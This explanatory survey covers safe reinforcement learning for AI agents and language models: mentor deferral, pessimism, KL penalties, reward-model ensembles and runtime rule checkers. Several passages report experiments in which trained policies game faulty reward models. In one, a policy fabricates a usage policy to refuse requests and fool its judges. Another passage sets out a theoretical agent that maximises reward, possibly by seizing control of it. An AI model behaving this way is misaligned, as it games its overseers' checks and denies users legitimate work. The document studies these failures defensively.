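Suppose the parcel robot considers three rules the mentor might follow: slow down within 1, 2 or 3 metres of the stairs. The mentor slows down within 2 metres. Each rule starts with a weight of one third, and at each step the robot picks a speed with probability proportional to the total weight of the rules that recommend that speed. Let ε be 0.5 metres and L be 0.01 per metre.

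| Distance to stairs | Proposed speed | Nearest stored answer with that speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | Full | None | Asks; mentor shows full speed |
| 3.8 m | Full | 0.2 m away | Drives at full speed |
| 2.3 m | Slow | None | Asks; mentor shows full speed |
| 1.9 m | Full | 0.4 m away | Drives at full speed, which is an error |
| 1.2 m | Full | 1.1 m away | Asks; mentor shows slow |
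| 1.4 m | Slow | 0.2 m away | Slows down |

The error at 1.9 metres adds at most 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%, to the risk of catastrophe. At 1.2 metres, the same proposal could have added more than 1%, but the distance check made the robot ask the mentor.

The robot also sometimes asks at random and uses the answers to adjust the weights. If it had asked at random on the step at 1.2 metres, the 1-metre rule would have been wrong, and its weight would have dropped from 33% to about 16%.

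With ε fixed, the risk from errors could add up, so the algorithm uses a smaller ε for a longer run. This reduces the risk from each error but requires more questions. The algorithm needs to know the length of the run in advance, but a standard trick removes this requirement by restarting it with double the length each time.

### From survival to reward

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve nothing. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to reward in MDPs where some transitions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and then act independently. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, regret grows by one point on every later step.

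Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T (they are sublinear in T), though the total loss can still keep growing. For example, if both grew as T^(3/4), the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question would be about 10% after 10,000 steps and 1% after 100 million.

The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

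1. Start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions and sees the right answer after every step. Let it see the answer only on randomly chosen steps. It makes more errors, but the number is still limited.
2. Add the distance check. The algorithm now avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor.
3. Leave the algorithm unchanged and show that it also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

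The third step is surprising, since avoiding catastrophe doesn't usually guarantee a high reward. It works because the algorithm never uses the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Applying the guarantee to payoffs based on the transition probabilities shows that the agent visits states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor. An error can reduce the reward by at most one point on each step, so the regret is at most about T times the total regret in the catastrophe problem. Because that total approaches zero, the regret grows more slowly than T.

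The agent never uses observed rewards either. It earns reward by imitating the mentor, and it has no way to tell when another action would be better.

### The cost of many dimensions

The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. If the agent needs an answer within a tenth of the range in each dimension, it needs about 10 answers for one dimension, 100 for two and 10 billion for ten. In the bounds of Plaut and colleagues, regret and questions both grow as

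T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from constants and logarithms. Ignoring those, the bounds give the following figures:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question after 1 million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the bound is useful only if a few features capture everything that matters. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

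### Pessimism about what has never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses a countable list of possible world models rather than a measure of similarity. The list may be long enough to include every environment that a computer could simulate. The agent gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, say 99.9%, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. Offline methods apply a similar pessimism to fixed data, but this agent can ask a mentor for help when every option looks bad.

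At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It defers to the mentor if the agent's own worst-case value is zero, or if the sampled mentor would earn more in the sampled world than that value plus a random margin. The probability of deferring approaches zero over time, and the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

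The safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, there is a model that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. No observation before E can distinguish this model from the truth, so it remains plausible. If β is high enough, the agent includes it among the models it considers, and every action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or asks the mentor.

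The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does is at most (1 − β) divided by the initial probability of this model. If that initial probability is 0.001, a β of 0.9999 limits the risk to 10%. Nobody has to describe E or think of it beforehand, but a computer must be able to recognise it within the time and memory allowed for the world models.

The agent treats harmless novelties the same way as disasters. The algorithm is also intractable for any rich set of models, and its performance guarantee doesn't cover how long learning takes. Plaut and colleagues add that the guarantee compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation, so it doesn't count reward already lost through earlier errors.

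Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of −L possible. After many good rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. It maximises ordinary expected reward, and a mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 199, a 1% chance of receiving −199 forever is enough for the mentor to take over, even if the agent would otherwise receive the maximum reward of 1, since 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1.

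If L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes a given event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. The agent can have several mentors, and it learns to do about as well as the best of them on all but a shrinking share of steps.

The agent learns from the mentors by handing over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for periods that slowly get longer. The share of time under a mentor approaches zero, but possibly very slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, each handover around step 1 million lasts about 230 steps, and the agent acts for only about 100 steps in between. A mentor is therefore still in control about 70% of the time, and the share falls below 5% only after about a trillion steps. The agent is also incomputable, so any practical version would only approximate it.

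### An advisor who is rarely right but never disastrous

The agent in Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, can learn to do much better than its advisor. The advisor only has to be "sane", meaning it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it has at least some small probability of taking a long-term optimal action. An advisor who chooses the best action one time in twenty, and a harmless but useless one otherwise, would qualify.

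The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's policy. It samples a hypothesis, plans the best policy for it and follows that policy for a while before sampling again. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor never takes a disastrous one. Otherwise, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor.

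Suppose a robot wants to turn left at a junction, but under one hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, the advisor never turns left there. The left turn could be a trap, so the robot delegates the decision to the advisor. If the advisor turns left, the robot can rule out that hypothesis and make the turn by itself next time.

With a discount factor γ, rewards matter for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound on the regret grows as the 3/4 power of this number, and the bound on the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. For 10,000 steps, these powers are 1,000 and 10. Both bounds also include a factor that grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so the list of hypotheses has to be short. The analysis also requires a finite number of states.

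| Method | What it assumes about the mentor | What the agent learns to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | A policy from a known, learnable class, with advice that carries over to similar states | The mentor |
| Cohen and Hutter | A policy on the agent's countable list; safety also requires that the mentor avoids the harm | At least the mentor |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | At least one mentor; safety requires that none of them causes the harm | At least the best mentor |
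| Kosoy | Never disastrous, sometimes optimal, and described by one of the hypotheses | The best possible policy |

### How good must the mentor be?

Asking a mentor what to do demands less than asking them to veto bad plans, because the mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human supervisor may fail to see that a complicated sequence of actions will end badly, even if the supervisor would never carry out such a sequence.

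A guarantee that an agent will do about as well as its mentor offers little protection if the mentor is poor. A mentor with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe per step causes one within 10,000 steps about 63% of the time, and an agent that behaves the same way has no regret relative to that mentor. The mentor also has to cope with situations that the agent created. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem for agents with several mentors, since each mentor has to deal with the consequences of what the agent and the other mentors have done.

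### Will the mentor answer in time?

All of these models assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how this can fail. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some late responses added to the congestion, and the company paused its service. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. A car might therefore have been unable to reach anyone. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure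 in the cars.

A low average number of questions would not have prevented this. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question a day and each answer takes a minute. One person on duty at a time can usually handle the questions if they are spread out, but it takes 100 people if all the cars ask within the same ten minutes. Unfamiliar situations often affect many agents at once, and the theory counts only one agent's questions.

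*Learning When Not to Learn* studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. When it acts, it follows an existing policy that works in familiar situations but can do unlimited harm elsewhere. The paper proves that an agent that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret, and that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every situation is far from familiar. However, a cautious agent can learn where acting is worthwhile if situations come from a fixed distribution and the reward changes gradually, though its regret bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. The approach also requires abstaining to always be safe, which can fail in practice, since a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance.

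### Can the agent tell that a state is unfamiliar?

The distance between two situations is useful only if it reflects how much their dangers differ. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one should apply to the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as similar. A better measure would separate them, but somebody would have to know about the jump or find it in data. The algorithm also assumes that the agent can calculate these distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

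Current methods for detecting when an agent needs help are unreliable. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert for help. The agent had learned to run right, so without help it often jumped over the coin. When it asked for help because it was unsure which action to take, it had mostly already missed the coin and reached the right-hand wall.

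Asking for help improved the results with every method tested, but asking at random times worked better than asking when the agent was unsure, and about as well as using a dedicated anomaly detector. A helper policy trained on the new levels with access to the screen image did much better, and it asked only when the coin was present. A similar helper that saw only the agent's internal representation ignored the coin and asked near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent had probably never learned to represent the coin, because it could succeed during training by running right. If so, a detector that relies on the agent's internal state cannot detect that the coin has moved.

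A larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), also found no reliable method. It tested 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 simulated environments. The agents had to learn when to hand over without access to the expert or the new tasks they would face. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal policy trained with access to both.

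## Baselines, pessimism and runtime rules for language models

Developers first train a language model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers. The reward often comes from a second network, the reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons of answers and sometimes scores bad answers highly. To limit the harm from these errors, developers keep the language model close to an earlier version of itself or score its answers pessimistically. When the language model acts as an agent that runs code or uses websites, they can also check its actions against written rules.

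### The price of leaving the reference model

The baseline policy here is the reference model, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that it gives response y to a certain prompt, and let r(y) be the reward. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π, measured in nats. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as π favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat.

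*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier c, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β · ( log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1 ) + c = 0.

So log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response, and therefore

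π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. This has the form of Bayes' rule, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out. The reference model is the prior and the reward acts as evidence.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain response with probability 0.0001, and the reward model scores it 2 points above all the others, which have equal scores. The formula multiplies the response's odds by exp(2/β):

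| β | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | Over 99.99% |

At β = 0.2, the new policy is 5.7 nats from the reference model, which gives it a penalty of 1.14 points, but its average reward is 1.38 points higher.

If the response really is that good, the language model has improved, but if the reward model has overrated it, the language model now gives a bad answer two times out of three. SPIBB would have left such a rare response at its baseline probability, because the data contain too little evidence about it. The divergence penalty is the same whether the reward is reliable or a guess. It is certain to exclude a response only if the reference probability is exactly zero, and language models give almost no response a probability of zero.

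### Weak penalties and missing ones

Many developers now use a very small penalty coefficient β or drop the penalty entirely, especially when a program can check the answers. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematical reasoning, drops it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a β of 0.001 pulled the model back towards the reference during the second stage of training, and its score on a mathematics competition stopped improving. The developers then set β to zero.

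Projects still differ in how strong a penalty they use. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that different subjects call for different penalties, and that a weak penalty or none can be enough for mathematics. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by contrast, reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this. *Euston* (2026), a project to make a model less sycophantic about mathematics, used 0.001 and tested the model's general abilities separately because the penalty constrained it so little. Taken literally, the formula above implies that with a coefficient of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's odds by 22,026.

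A stronger penalty may not help against a faulty reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on scores from one "judge" model and measured the results with a larger judge, which stood in for the truth. They tried penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and all the policies exploited the first judge's errors in a similar way.

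The penalty is weakest when the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. Suppose one in 100 million of the reference model's responses mistakenly gets a reward of 10,000, while normal rewards are around 1. A policy that gives such a response 1% of the time gains about 100 points of average reward while diverging from the reference model by only 0.13 nats, and the other 99% of its responses are no better than before. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with size, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the reference model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works much better.

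Another benefit of staying close to the starting model is less forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the further a model moves from its starting point on a new task, the more it forgets of its old skills. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between divergence and forgetting.

### An imitator is not the person it imitates

Arguments that an agent is safe because it is penalized for diverging from a reference model assume that the reference model is safe. But if any policy can be trusted, it is that of the people whose text the model learned from, and the model only predicts what they would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people it imitates.

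The simplest version of the argument involves one action that a careful person would never take. The imitator cannot rule the action out, so it gives it a probability of 0.0001. The divergence of the person from the imitator is then only 0.0001 nats, so the imitation is excellent. The agent in the example above, which raises the probability to 69%, is 5.7 nats from the imitator. Its divergence from the person is infinite, because it often does something the person never does. Small divergences of the person and the agent from the imitator therefore don't limit the agent's divergence from the person.

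The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, so better imitation alone would not solve this. The ideal imitator considers every computer program that might describe the person, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as it observes the person's actions. For each program, a slightly longer one describes the same person until some event that has never happened before, then describes a reward maximiser. The imitator cannot distinguish the two programs from observations made before the event. If the extra instructions take up 100 bits, the imitator has to give the longer programs at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total weight.

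An agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then maximising reward. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats, however long it continues. Over a million later actions, that averages about 0.00007 nats per action. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relies on a similar construction, but its doubt makes it cautious, whereas the doubt here lets the agent maximise reward.

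More training data hardly helps. The bound depends on the amount of data only because the agent may have to wait for a more complicated event once the simple ones have happened. That event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

It is uncertain how much code the extra instructions need. They have to specify the event, the reward function and a number that depends on the agent's target and the history so far, and Cohen and colleagues admit that the length of this last part is hard to interpret. The argument matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, since a capable agent could obtain it by taking control of its own reward.

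### The silent teacher

To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, played the student and also served as the reference model. After each of the student's replies, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

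No constant penalty per token worked in the experiments. The agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a profitable strategy or never learned anything. It instead got a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get an empty reply, which counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and many empty replies fit into one conversation. The first few silences used most of the budget. After those, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it used very little more. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

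A budget of 10 nats allows the agent behavior that the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often, which would mean that the agent is further from people than from their imitator. They did not measure this, and text from the internet includes plenty of broken transcripts with empty lines, so Mixtral may have predicted its training data accurately. The experiment is better evidence that starting a simple habit can use up much of the budget while continuing it uses almost none. A limit on the average divergence per token would not catch this. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the budget, silence made up at least as large a share of them.

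Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps every description of the person that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these descriptions assigns to it. If three descriptions give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, it gets 0. The probabilities then usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true description is among those kept, an agent's divergence from the person is no greater than its divergence from this imitator. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a real language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

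### Scoring answers with several reward models

Developers can also apply pessimism to the reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. The third resembles the uncertainty penalties of offline reinforcement learning. With λ = 0.5, the methods would treat three made-up answers as follows:

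| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 2.3 |
| C | 2 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The average prefers B to A. The two pessimistic scores correct this, because the models disagree about B, but no method catches C.

Coste and colleagues measured overoptimisation, where a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data for the five smaller models. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

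In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Neither pessimistic score led to overoptimisation. The final quality was about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The plain average still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels.

With reinforcement learning, pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a divergence penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy improved much less.

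### Errors that all the reward models share

Each score is the sum of the true quality, an error shared by all the models, and an error specific to the model that gave the score. Averaging more models shrinks only the model-specific error. The variance also measures only that error, because a shared error moves all the scores equally, and the lowest score still contains the shared error in full. Training then steers the language model towards answers like C, where the shared error is largest.

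Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such errors in reward models trained on human judgements. They pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one model picked an answer as the best, the others scored it lower, and the difference was much larger for models with a different pretraining seed. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds therefore worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, the type Coste and colleagues used.

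Even the more varied ensembles of reward models failed in some ways. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats. All the reward models had learned the same wrong associations, so they gave these outputs similar scores.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school mathematics problems using scores from several evaluators instead of correct answers. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) attributes such failures to evaluators with related training data, architectures and preference signals.

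Judges built by different companies can share an error. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, a policy trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising the refusal. This fooled its own judge, a fine-tuned Qwen model, and the larger judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose high scores had made reasoning judges seem to solve the problem. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. An ensemble of these three judges would probably have given it high scores too.

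### Penalising unfamiliar answers

An answer's unfamiliarity might still give a warning when disagreement does not. One option is to replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all responses, minus 1. The χ² divergence grows with the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), while the KL divergence grows only with its logarithm. For the policy that raises a response from 0.01% to 69%, the KL divergence is 5.7 and the χ² divergence is about 4,700. With a χ² penalty and the same β of 0.2, the best policy would raise the response only to 0.06%.

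*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that the stronger χ² penalty, unlike the usual KL penalty, amounts to pessimism under uncertainty. In the experiments in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), χ² was often better than KL at preventing the exploitation of faulty rewards. But the χ² penalty also discourages rare answers that are better.

Other methods change the reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of answers that are atypical for the language model before choosing the best of several. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic and drops the divergence penalty. On a standard summarisation task, the resulting policy moved far from the behaviour in the data and still performed well. This suggests that distance from the data is harmless when the reward can be trusted, though one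 summarisation dataset is little evidence for other tasks.

### AgentSpec: rules for single actions

An agent that can delete files or send money needs limits on what it does as well as on how it learns. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing limits on an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when the agent tries to make a bank transfer, the software might check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, request the user's approval. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or prompt the language model to reconsider. The software intercepts each action before the agent carries it out, so the rules work with any model.

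Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Test | Result with handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 750 risky requests of 25 types | Over 90% of risky programs intercepted |
| Simulated household robot | 250 risky tasks of ten types | No hazardous task completed, compared with up to 79% per type without rules |
| Self-driving software | Eight scenarios that led to traffic violations | No violations |

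The figure for code depends on what counts as risky. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two types of request for which the agent wrote harmless code. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 run because they were harmless.

The rules lowered the household robot's success rate on safe tasks only slightly, from 59% to 54%. Checking them took a few milliseconds, compared with about 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task. The results show that the rules can stop known dangers. But the rule writers knew which risks the tests contained, so the tests didn't measure how many dangers a rule writer would overlook.

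Wang and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules from descriptions of the risks and, for the first two agents, a tenth of the test cases. These rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, the rules had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, so they missed more than a quarter of the hazards. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, even for watering plants.

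### ShieldAgent: rules from policy documents

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to turn laws and company policies into rules in temporal logic, the notation that classical shields use. At runtime, ShieldAgent finds the rules that apply to the proposed action and uses language models and other tools to decide whether each condition in them is true. A program then checks the rules against these answers.

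ShieldAgent gives each extracted rule a weight learned from examples, because the rules may be wrong and enforcing all of them strictly would cause many false alarms. It compares how well the situation fits the weighted rules with and without the action, and blocks the action if it worsens the fit by more than a chosen tolerance, so an action can break a rule and still be allowed.

The test set contains about 3,100 recorded runs of web agents on six kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and a customer database. To produce unsafe runs, Chen and colleagues tampered with either the agent's memory or the web pages. ShieldAgent classified 90% to 92% of the runs correctly and raised false alarms on about 5% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, with the complete policy in its prompt, classified 73% to 76% correctly. Each ShieldAgent check took over 30 seconds.

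The results were weaker when ShieldAgent gave a working agent feedback on each step. The table shows how often the agent kept to the policy on tasks it completed:

| Site | Agent alone | With ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| Content management | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| Reddit | 45.9% | 60.2% |
| GitLab | 22.8% | 50.7% |
| Maps | 67.9% | 80.5% |
| Customer database | 36.0% | 55.9% |

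ShieldAgent beat every alternative on all six sites, but the agent it guarded still broke the policy on a fifth to a half of the tasks it completed.

### What is missing compared with a formal shield

AgentSpec and ShieldAgent cannot offer a classical shield's guarantee, mainly because they have no model of what happens after an action. They check each proposed action using only what has happened so far. This is enough when a single recognisable step does the damage, such as pouring water onto a laptop. It fails if an agent deletes old backups, which no rule forbids, and later installs an update that destroys the only remaining copy. Someone could write a rule about backups, but they would have to think of the problem first, whereas a classical shield would find it by calculation.

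The proof for a classical shield also assumes that the current state is known. AgentSpec must infer facts such as "this command is destructive" from program text, and ShieldAgent relies partly on language models to determine which facts hold. ShieldAgent's formal verification step shows that a rule follows from the models' answers, but doesn't check whether those answers are right. Its rule weights further weaken the guarantee, because an action that breaks a genuine rule can still pass.

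Unlike a classical shield, AgentSpec cannot ensure that the agent always has a safe action left, and it often falls back on stopping the agent or asking the user. Stopping is harmless before a bank transfer, but it may leave both copies of a database unusable if the agent is halfway through moving it.
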